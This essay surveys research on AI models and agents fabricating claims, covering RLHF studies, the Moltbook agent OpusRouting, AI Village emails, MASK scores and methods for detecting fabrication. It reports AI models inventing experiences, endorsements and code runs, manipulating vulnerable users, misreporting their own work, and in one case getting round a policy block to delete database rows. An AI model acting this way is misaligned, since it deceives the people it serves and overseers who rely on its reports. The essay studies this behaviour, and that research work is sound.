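Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did measure truthfulness after training on ratings, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. People then had only three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In a second task, programmers had ten minutes to judge a program.

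Training on human preferences for the questions, and on a simple imitation of them for the programs, made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. With one reward model, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The researchers found that the trained model defended wrong answers by picking out favourable evidence or making some up, which is fabrication in the sense used here.

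Critics have since questioned whether human ratings were to blame. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that some inputs were cut off, including about 35% of the prompts in the programming task, so the models in training lacked information they needed. The critics report that fixing the problems in the one setting they investigated reversed the result, with training greatly improving correctness. By their account, Wen and colleagues considered the reward models' flaws an intrinsic part of the experiment. A second version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, acknowledges that the critics did not repeat the tests with people.

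If the critics are right, the study is weaker evidence about ordinary training on ratings, but it may still be evidence about fabrication. A model that has not received the relevant part of a passage can't quote it, and a reward model in the same position can't tell real evidence from invented evidence. Rewarding persuasive arguments under those conditions is likely to produce invented evidence. Corbitt says his reward model did receive the article, but it had little opportunity to learn to compare the article with the title.

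Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Machine Bullshit*. They tested an assistant in a simulated shop where the customer could see only each product's price. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had it, knew that it didn't, or didn't know either way. A language model then classified the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

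| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there: before | After | Left it uncertain: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row exactly matches the definition of a fabricated claim, because the assistant had no basis for saying the feature was there. It usually left the question open before training, but afterwards it claimed the feature was there more than four times out of five. The last row is arguably worse, because the assistant contradicted what it had been told.

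The trained model might have become confused about the products rather than careless about the truth. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and measured its belief by the probability it gave to an answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because the index measures indifference to the truth. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still mostly knew the facts, but that its claims depended on them much less after training.

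They compared the model only with an earlier version of itself, but further training alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 64 points, since the shifts in Xing and colleagues' controls were smaller. More important for the present question, the model was rewarded for satisfying customers, not an audience on a social network, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would also invent features in a public post. It does show that a model can become far more likely to fabricate without being trained on popular posts, if it is rewarded for satisfying people immediately.

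A model may also learn which people it can mislead. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average fabrication rate can hide this behavior. If a model made up a claim in every reply to 2% of its users and in no others, a random check would find fabrication in about 2% of replies, close to the 1.66% of Qwen's posts that El and Zou's judge flagged before any training for likes.

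## Agents that post on their own accounts

An agent that posts from its own account usually receives no further training, so any new reason to seek engagement must come from the text in its context. The case of the agent that made up a 14-file coding task is well documented because its owner compared its posts with what had happened and then asked the agent to explain them.

### OpusRouting

In February 2026, a user ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent on Moltbook under the name OpusRouting. By his account, it started on an empty server, and the only information it had was its name and the topic of earlier posts, combinatorial optimisation (problems such as finding the shortest delivery route).

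In its first post, OpusRouting claimed to have spent months specialising in scheduling, routing and resource allocation. It had taken this specialism from a post by another copy of Opus 4.6, which had worked on such problems for about a day, and had exaggerated the time spent.

In the second post, the agent wrote that "my human" had asked it to refactor a codebase, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. It said that fourteen files needed changes and that some had to be changed before others. The agent's owner had never asked for anything like this.

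OpusRouting later wrote a program that ran in the background and automatically upvoted and answered other agents' posts. It then posted that the program had been running for three days, but the owner said it had been about an hour. In another remark, apparently about the same post, he wrote that it had been a few hours and that the claim might just be a mistake, because language models have trouble keeping track of time.

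The refactoring story is the clearest fabrication of the three, since the owner knew of nothing that OpusRouting could have based it on. But its subject may have come from Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site's instructions to agents included the suggestion "share something you helped your human with today". Li found 521 posts of this kind among 91,792. An agent that has helped nobody that day can follow the suggestion only by making something up, but the posts don't show how many of the favours were real. The owner doesn't say whether OpusRouting had read the suggestion.

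*Autoreflection* (2026) points out that the models behind the agents in Moltbook's first weeks had finished training before the site existed, so whatever the agents wrote about it must have come from their context. The agents could also have got the idea of posting about a favour for "my human" from their context, and the ability to fill in a convincing job with 14 files from training, perhaps on forum text.

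### Two accounts of the instructions

The owner first summarised his experiment as running the model with no instructions except to get followers. When somebody asked for the exact prompt, he wrote that there had been no real initial prompt and that he had at first told the agent just to post about what it felt like. He said that at some point he told it to maximise its number of followers, but only if it felt comfortable doing so. He then let it run in a loop, and when it stopped, he told it to do whatever it wanted.

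OpusRouting, by contrast, wrote that its instructions amounted to "do what you want" and that its owner had not told it to maximise karma, the site's vote score. Its notes did include a growth strategy of targeting posts with 3 to 50 upvotes, replying to all comments and following everyone whose posts it commented on. It claimed to have developed these tactics itself by observing what worked.

Both accounts may be literally true, since the owner had asked for followers and the agent denied being given an order about karma. The agent may also have lost access to the owner's instruction. It could report only what was in its context or notes, and an instruction from an earlier session might have been in neither, even if it had shaped the tactics in the notes.

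The order of events matters more. If the owner asked for followers before the first post, all three false claims could be responses to that request. If he asked afterwards, the request can't explain the claims about months of experience and the refactoring job. His short summary suggests that he asked before the first post, but his longer answer suggests that he asked afterwards. Reactions to OpusRouting's own posts can't explain the false claim in its first post, because it hadn't received any yet, though it may have read other agents' popular posts.

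The agents were evidently focusing on engagement at some stage. Several copies of the model ran on the server and exchanged messages, and the owner reports that they sometimes wrote about taking a break from focusing on engagement to read posts instead. He did not run the same model with the same notes and no request for followers, so the case shows that an agent with an engagement goal fabricated claims, but not whether it would have done so without that goal.

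### The agent's explanation

When the owner pointed out that he had never requested any refactoring, OpusRouting agreed that it had made up the story. It wrote that it had no real experiences to draw on at the time and had borrowed the form of posts that contain specific anecdotes. It denied intending to deceive and said it didn't think it had invented anything in its later posts. After the owner mentioned the three days, OpusRouting wrote that it had chosen the number to make the post more dramatic.

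He also asked the agent to respond to the question about its prompt. The agent replied that the cause was instead the platform's incentives. According to its reply, specific details attract engagement and nobody checks how long a program has been running, so inventing a detail brings a benefit at almost no risk.

This is a reasonable theory of why an agent might fabricate, and it resembles what happened in El and Zou's experiment, where readers chose between posts without seeing the article. But it is weak evidence of what caused these particular posts.

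OpusRouting may just have written an answer that fitted the preceding text, like the model in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. Its owner also supplied much of the answer by telling it that its claims were false before it explained them. A model is likely to continue such a conversation by confessing and giving a motive, whether or not the motive is real.

OpusRouting's explanation also changed with the evidence. At first, it said it had fabricated because it lacked real material, and that it had since stopped. When its owner pointed out a false claim about real material, it gave drama as the reason, and then incentives. If the agent had simply lost track of time, as its owner had suggested, it could have written the same post and made the same confession when asked the same questions.

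Records from before the post would be better evidence. If the agent's earlier notes included a tip that dramatic numbers do well, that would support its explanation, while a wrong start time in them would point to an error. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of a companion chatbot, observes that people rarely check a deployed agent's account of itself against the agent's records. Apart from the owner's corrections, nobody appears to have done this for OpusRouting.

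### Emails from the AI Village

AI Village is a project that runs language models as agents and gives them shared goals. In November 2025, its *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reviewed the agents' emails to charities, game journalists and podcast hosts. Emails receive no likes, but the agents had a similar reason to impress their readers, because they were trying to get people to adopt a tool or try a game.

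Four Claude models in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks, most of which contained false statements. The models had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

| Model | Emails attempted | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | About 300 in total | In most emails, including invented endorsements or users from all four models |
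| GPT-5 | 7 | The same pattern, including invented endorsements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | None found |
| o3 | 0 | – |

The first batch promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which Opus 4.1 had built to help reduce global poverty. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. It sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In its recorded reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 took the rejection as a sign that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also validated it.

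The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told one recipient that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool. Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted it, and Opus 4.1 claimed that Heifer was deploying it globally. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes.

Some of this began when Sonnet 4.5 misread a polite refusal. Its message gave the others a basis for saying that Heifer had validated the tool, but they had no basis for claiming a global deployment. Opus 4.1's notes, which were part of every prompt it received, contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim and the rejection that Opus 4.1 itself had received, so a lack of information can't explain its emails.

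The second batch promoted a copy of the New York Times word game *Connections*, after the agents received the goal of creating a popular daily puzzle. Unlike in the first batch, the false claims did not start with a misread letter. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and usage figures. Sonnet 4.5 claimed to have followed a channel called Wanderbots "for years", an invented experience like OpusRouting's months of work.

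AI Village found no agent that stated an intention to lie in its recorded reasoning. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its usage figures, its reasoning contained only a short note about growth figures "to demonstrate relevance". This suggests that the figures were meant to persuade, which gives some support to the incentive explanation. But promotional emails normally contain such figures, so a model imitating one would also plan to include them and then have no true ones to use.

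We can't rank the models fairly from these counts. AI Village gives no separate totals for the four Claudes, and Gemini wrote only seven emails, too few to estimate reliably how often it fabricates. If Gemini invented something in 35% of its emails, independently each time, it would still have about a 5% chance of writing seven in a row without a fabrication. In the puzzle batch, most of the Claudes also stayed accurate for their first five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before reaching the point where they became inaccurate.

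The same models also made false claims when they were not promoting anything. Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles. Sonnet 3.7 had not run any tests when it claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots. This behaviour therefore does not require an outside audience, although an audience may make it more frequent.

An agent can also repeat a claim it invented because its memory no longer records that the claim was invented. When o3 needed a name and a password for a new account, it made up plausible ones. AI Village suspected that the note saying they were made up would be lost when o3's memory was later compressed, and found that o3 invented data and later treated it as real far more than the other models did. If OpusRouting's notes had recorded the refactoring story as fact, a later session could have repeated it without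 fabricating anything.

### Grok's instructions

xAI has attributed some of its chatbot's worst posts to a prompt. In July 2025, Grok posted extremist replies on X, and the company explained that instructions to mirror users and keep replies engaging had contributed. If xAI is right, a few sentences of text changed what a public account posted without any new training, as one would expect if a posting incentive can work through the context alone.

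This episode concerned tone more than fabrication. A bot can repeat an extremist's opinions without inventing any facts. The bot was also following both instructions at once, so the episode doesn't show what a request to be engaging would have done by itself. Copying the user may have been enough to produce the extremism.

### Votes and comments on Moltbook

Researchers have also studied Moltbook as a whole. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in its first nine days. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues had collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents by mid-June.

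*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. An agent that copied popular posts would therefore learn from a small and unusual sample.

Zhang and colleagues found that posts containing attacks had an average score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 of normal posts, and received about twice as many comments (8.0 compared with 3.8). "Attack" here covers attempts to manipulate other agents or plant instructions for them, as well as hostility to humans. The researchers detected these posts by matching text patterns and did not check whether any were true. One of their examples, which reports a flaw in Moltbook's own voting system, could be both dangerous and accurate.

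The sixfold difference is also less reliable than it looks. The four highest-scoring posts were all attacks and totaled about 2.8 million points. Yet the paper's other averages imply that all the attack posts, roughly 5,600 of them, totaled only 1.7 million. The published average therefore cannot include all four posts at their listed scores, and it's unclear which posts it covers. A median would have been more informative because a few extreme posts have little effect on it.

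Those scores may not reflect a real audience. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the dataset, although Moltbook claimed many more registered accounts. Three of the four top posts came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, which are among the four accounts that Li identifies as a bot farm under a single operator. If whoever ran these accounts could also inflate votes, the high scores are not evidence that other agents liked the posts.

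Comments are hardly a better sign of interest. Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first one was 16 seconds, and 51.2% of all comments were exact copies of templates. This audience probably isn't checking facts, which fits OpusRouting's theory, but it isn't clearly rewarding good stories either. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a post's length and its score. They did not measure how specific or dramatic posts were, so the claim that specific details win votes on Moltbook remains untested.

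*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found a much smaller advantage for propaganda. GPT-4o-mini labeled 673,127 posts, classing 6.3% as propaganda and 1.0% as political propaganda. Propaganda posts received an average of 7.8 comments, compared with 7.0 for other posts. Because the labels depended on persuasive technique, the propaganda category includes true posts full of slogans and excludes calm posts with invented statistics.

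Li found that posts that followed Moltbook's own suggestions averaged 72.88 upvotes, compared with 17.53 for other posts. Some were stories about helping "my human", but most were reflections on life as an AI. The comparison doesn't separate true stories from invented ones, but it suggests that an agent could have earned votes on Moltbook by writing the kind of anecdote that OpusRouting made up.

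### Do agents respond to votes?

Votes can encourage fabrication without further training only if agents change what they write in response. Two studies from February 2026 appear to disagree about whether they do. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts moved further from the persona their owners had given them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concluded that votes and comments had a negligible influence on what agents wrote next.

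The second study tested whether an agent's next posts were closer in meaning and wording to its earlier successes than to its earlier failures. On average they were not, and the results were similar to those from randomly shuffled data.

Both findings can be true, because an agent can post more often after a success without imitating it, and can drift away from its persona in any direction. The owner may also respond to a successful post by running the agent more. Neither study measured whether posts became less truthful after upvotes. The second finding is more relevant to fabrication, because if an agent is learning from votes to invent stories, its new posts should begin to resemble its popular ones. An average could still hide a minority of agents that do this, such as those that keep notes on what worked, as OpusRouting did.

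An agent's behaviour seems to depend more on what its owner writes than on votes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and memory. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier evidence that behaviour depends mainly on the personality file and little on social feedback. An owner who asks for followers in such a file gives the agent an incentive to attract engagement, even if the agent ignores every vote.

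Lai and colleagues found that, over a longer period, the agents' posts became less varied, slightly more like one another, and modestly less like a sample of human posts on Reddit. This complicates the idea that agents simply reproduce the forum text they were trained on. The agents may have started out writing like forum users, but they also read each other's posts. However, the measure reflects topic and style as well as novelty, and the researchers did not assess whether the posts were true.

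### Which studies checked for falsehood?

Originality.ai, a company that sells fact-checking and AI-detection software, claims in *MoltBook’s Viral Agent Posts Produce 3 x More Harmful Factual Errors* that Moltbook posts contained three times as many harmful inaccuracies as Reddit posts on the same kinds of topics. The company used its own software to judge the posts. It says it examined "hundreds" of them, but it doesn't report the exact number, the error rates behind the ratio, or how often the software is wrong.

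The sample is an even bigger problem, because it consisted of Moltbook posts that were trending on X. People share what surprises them, so these posts may have been less accurate than ordinary ones. If 10% of posts on both sites contained a harmful error, and those posts were 3.9 times as likely to trend as the rest, 30% of the trending posts would contain one. Moltbook's error rate would then appear to be three times Reddit's, even though the two were equal. Vosoughi and colleagues' estimate for false news was lower, at 1.7 times, so selection of that size would explain only part of the difference. But they studied retweets of news, not screenshots of posts by AI agents.

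Some of the trending material may not have come from agents. Li recounts an investigation that found several viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Originality.ai's examples are also broad, including market predictions, a statement about the nature of consciousness and the claim that Claude can "shape the future". A fact-checker can compare a token's price with public records, but it can't verify whether somebody asked an agent to refactor 14 files. So even a careful version of this study would miss most invented experiences.

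In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) also measured truthfulness, but in a model trained on Moltbook posts rather than in the posts themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days. Its score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 23.1% with light training and to 18.7% with the heaviest. Training on the same number of Reddit posts had almost the same effect, lowering the score to between 20.9% and 21.4%. After the heaviest training, the Moltbook and Reddit models differed by about 22 of the test's 817 questions, which could easily be chance.

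This is one of the few direct tests of how training on forum posts affects truthfulness, and the effect is large. But it doesn't show that the model learned falsehoods from the posts. Guessing would score a little over 20% on a test with four or five options per question, so the trained models may instead have lost much of their ability to tell true answers from false ones. This fits The Gradient's explanation of GPT-4chan's score, except that Qwen started above the level of guessing and fell towards it.

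Brach and colleagues conclude that the decline is a general effect of fine-tuning on social media content. They didn't train a control on other text, such as news or encyclopedia articles, so the decline could equally come from fine-tuning on almost any raw text. They also trained on posts regardless of votes, so the experiment can't show whether popular posts do more harm.

| Study | What it measured | Did it check whether posts were true? |
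|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores and comments for posts with attacks | No |
| Jose and colleagues | Propaganda and the comments on it | No |
| Li | Signs of human direction, and upvotes | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Variety and similarity of posts | No |
| Brach and colleagues | Truthfulness of a model trained on the posts | No |
| Originality.ai | Harmful errors in posts trending on X | Yes, with its own software |

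### People and bot farms behind the accounts

Even a reliable count of false posts would not show how often agents fabricate, because people directed many of the accounts. Li reports that Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, which security researchers traced to roughly 17,000 human accounts. A security flaw had also let people post under any agent's name. An invented story on Moltbook may therefore come from a person, or from an agent whose owner asked for it.

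Li estimated how many agents ran on their own from the timing of their posts. Agents that use OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook accounts, run at regular intervals, often every four hours or more, but a person can also prompt them at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggested that the agent followed its schedule, and a ratio above 1 suggested that a person was intervening. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% had a ratio below 0.5, 36.8% had one above 1, and the rest were in between.

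This measure is clever but noisy. The site was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap would have a ratio of about 1.5, so it would look human-directed unless the calculation excluded the long gap. Irregular timing also doesn't show who chose the words. OpusRouting's owner restarted it now and then, which would make its timing irregular, but he says he told it to do whatever it wanted.

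Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, to the first account to post about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. This is weak evidence that the themes came from humans, because if 26.5% of accounts have regular timing, four accounts picked at random, the number that could be classified here, would include no regular one about 29% of the time.

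The evidence for bot farms is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The same four accounts wrote 28% of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. Studies that use comment counts from that period to measure what agents find interesting are therefore partly measuring the output of one operator's script.

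Copied posts can also inflate counts of fabricated claims. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, and one group of 136 accounts posted the same message about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. If such a message contained a false claim, a simple count would include 2,411 fabrications, although somebody had written it once and told the accounts to repeat it.

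Human direction can make fabrication by agents look rarer than it is as easily as it can make it look more common. When an agent writes that its owner asked for help with some code, the claim may well be true, but it can be checked only by asking the owner or reading the agent's logs. Moltbook's public data include neither the logs nor the owners' testimony. OpusRouting's false claims came to light because its owner read the posts, remembered what he had asked for and published the discrepancies.

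## How fabrication is measured and its cause traced

Identifying a fabricated claim requires comparing the post with something outside it. OpusRouting's owner compared the post with his memory of what he had asked for. Researchers can also use the text the writer worked from, public evidence, the agent's logs, or the model's own answers to neutral questions. Each comparison misses some fabricated claims and flags some honest ones, so a published fabrication rate depends on the method as well as the agent.

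### Comparing a post with its source

Fabrication is easiest to measure when the writer works from a single document, as the models in El and Zou's experiment did. A model judge receives the document, the post and a question, such as whether the post contains a number that isn't in the document. A narrow question is easier to answer consistently, but it misses more kinds of fabrication.

The judge can also correctly find that a number is missing from the article but wrongly label it fabricated. The number may have a basis elsewhere, like the French Open's "over 80 years".

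Ren and colleagues found that judges were unreliable when asked directly whether two texts agreed. They instead had the judge extract the relevant value from each text and used an ordinary program to compare the values. In the Quetta example, the judge would extract "80" from the post and "at least 78" from the article. A person can check those two values more easily than a bare verdict. Somebody still has to decide in advance whether rounding 78 to 80 counts as fabrication.

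A post may also contain text that misleads the judge. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text under review) among the ways to make a model verifier fail. This hardly matters for Qwen's news posts, but it could on Moltbook, where some posts contain instructions aimed at any model that reads them.

### Checking public claims against evidence

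When there is no single source to compare a post against, a checker can pick out the post's factual claims, search for documents about each one, and decide whether the documents support it. This works for claims about a token's price or a charity's public announcements.

Wei and colleagues describe how attackers can plant documents in the collection that a checker searches, or reword a claim so that the search returns different evidence. A checker that browses and uses tools can also carry an early mistake through all its later steps. Repeated claims can mislead a checker even without an attacker. If the agents in AI Village had posted their claims about Heifer publicly, a checker might have found several versions and counted them as independent confirmation.

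Even a perfect search can show only whether a claim is true, not whether its author had a basis for it. When an agent makes claims about its private activities, a search will usually find no evidence either way. Researchers should therefore report how many claims they could not verify. If they exclude those claims from the total, an agent that writes only about imaginary jobs for "my human" could appear to have fabricated nothing.

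### Comparing an agent's account with its logs

A checker can use logs to verify or refute many of an agent's claims about its own actions. The checker lists these claims in a post, looks for the command, message or tool output that matches each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. If an agent claims that a program has been running for three days, the checker needs the program's start time and the time of the post.

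The record used to check a post has to come from the software that runs the agent, because notes the agent wrote itself may contain the same fabrication. A missing entry is evidence of fabrication only if the log would have recorded the event. For example, if an agent posts that its owner asked for a refactoring, but the owner can also reach it through a second app that keeps no log, the absence of a logged request is weak evidence that the agent made it up.

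Researchers can avoid this problem by building tests in which they know which tools or inputs the agent lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude models, describes checks for whether a model claims to have tools it wasn't given or makes up the content of missing inputs.

Such claims also turn up in ordinary work. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, describes one case in which Claude said it was looking after pull requests (proposed code changes) when it wasn't, and another in which it fabricated a check of which model was associated with a transcript.

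### Comparing answers under pressure with neutral answers

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether a model's statements contradict the answers it gives when it is not pressured to lie. It has 1,500 examples, including 500 kept private to detect overfitting to the public ones. Each example concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

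The model first receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It then receives the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also answers two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A judge extracts the position from each answer, and a program compares the positions. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the belief and as honest if it matches. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

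There are six types of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to defend an earlier falsehood, continue a draft that contains one, or write disinformation. Others concern well-known facts or facts that appear only in the prompt. The type closest to El and Zou's experiment tests whether a model invents statistics. This type accounts for only 42 of the 500 private examples (8.4%), according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models.

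The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can raise it by evading questions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always evades would score 0% for lying, and that their test counts lies of omission as evasion. Ignorance also raises the score, because a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as contradicting it. The smallest Llama model they tested had the lowest lying rate of any model, 13.1%, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of examples. In the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

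This makes MASK a poor measure of fabrication in the sense used here. An agent that makes up a usage figure may have no belief about the true figure, in which case MASK would not count the claim as a lie. The same is true of the shop assistants in Liang and colleagues' experiment that claimed a feature without knowing whether the product had it.

Scores have improved a great deal for at least some developers since the benchmark appeared in March 2025. The table combines different sets of examples and grading rules, so small differences between its rows mean little.

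| Model | Share of lies | Test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | All 1,500 examples | Ren and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | All 1,500 examples | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | All 1,500 examples | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 4.7% | Private examples | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | MASK | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
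| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | MASK | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews an independent test of seven newer models. Most still fit the original finding that models trained with more computing power lie more under pressure, but two were much more honest than that trend predicts. The preview doesn't name the two models or give their scores.

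The pressure prompts are also becoming outdated. Scale Labs explains that contributors wrote them against seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a newer model may do well partly because the prompts target other models' weaknesses. The prompts are also designed to produce lies, so the rate of lying under them is not an estimate of how often a model lies in ordinary posts.

Scores also depend on what counts as a lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* cites a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 on MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) still used the MASK dataset, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. On MASK-Rectified, Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. These models were trained differently, so we can't attribute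 the whole difference to the new rule.

The exemption is reasonable for a model that a user has asked to play a salesman, but it is harder to apply to an agent on a social network. Even if OpusRouting was role-playing a busy coding assistant when it posted its refactoring story, readers had no way of knowing that.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Many of these methods rely on a model judge at some step, and a judge's mistakes matter most when fabrication is rare. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated posts that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean posts that it flags. The flagged rate is then

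flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For example, El and Zou's judge flagged 1.66% of Qwen's posts before training for likes and 4.79% afterwards. The table shows how the corrected figures depend on the judge's false-positive rate, assuming it catches 80% of fabricated posts.

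| False-positive rate | True rate before | True rate after | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.9-fold | 3.9 points |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 3.7-fold | 3.9 points |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7-fold | 4.0 points |
| 1.5% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 21-fold | 4.0 points |

The absolute rise hardly changes because false positives add almost the same amount to both flagged rates, so subtraction removes most of their effect. The relative rise is more sensitive because it divides by the estimated rate before training, which is small and shrinks towards zero as the assumed false-positive rate approaches 1.66%. Assuming that the judge wrongly flags one clean post in a hundred, a low error rate by most standards, changes the estimated increase from threefold to nearly sixfold.

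The absolute rise still depends on the judge's sensitivity. With no false positives, it is 3.1 points if the judge catches every fabricated post and 6.3 points if it catches half. Researchers can narrow this range by checking more posts by hand. The judge would have to label about 300 clean posts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%. El and Zou's check of 20 posts is far too small for this. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples and found that their automated labels matched manual ones 86.4% of the time, but agreement alone doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

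The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after training. If Qwen learned to put more numbers in its posts, the judge had more chances to wrongly flag a post. At 80% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to rise from 1% to about 4.2% to explain the whole increase in flagged posts. This is possible, so researchers need to check samples from both versions of the model.

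### Confessions and internal readings

Asking the model whether it made something up takes fewer resources. Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie, then asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers. Its self-reports matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases that were clearly honest or dishonest.

OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, across five tests of hallucination, the model hallucinated and confessed 39.2% of the time, hallucinated without confessing 2.9% of the time, confessed falsely 11% of the time, and did neither 42.2% of the time. It therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, and confessed falsely in about 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated.

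Those error rates are tolerable when nearly half of the answers are hallucinated, but they would be too high for finding rare fabrications. If 1.66% of 1,000 posts were fabricated, the model's confessions would flag about 15 of the 17 fabricated posts but also wrongly flag about 200 honest ones. Confessions also won't reveal errors that the model doesn't detect.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activations. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates these activations into short plain-language descriptions. In some transcripts where the model invented facts, the descriptions referred to the content as fabrication. In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting database rows, and the model used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the workaround as approved by the user, though the user had not approved it.

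The tool's descriptions are generated text and may be wrong. If they are accurate, the invented facts look more like knowing fabrication and the deletion more like confusion, although the model lacked support for both. Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the findings don't show how common either case is.

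### Fabrication without a social media audience

Likes can't explain some fabricated claims, because models also make them in conversations where nobody can give likes. In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in ordinary conversations. It found that o3 frequently claimed to have done things it had not done, such as running code, and made up further details when users questioned it. In one answer, o3 claimed to have run the code outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, and to have copied the numbers over. Transluce also found such claims from o1 and o3-mini.

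We can reject the claim about the laptop without checking a log, because o3 doesn't own one. The claim describes an invented experience, much like OpusRouting's refactoring job, but o3 had no account or followers to gain. A model can therefore fabricate claims without an engagement goal, so finding fabricated claims on a social network isn't enough to show that the network's votes caused them.

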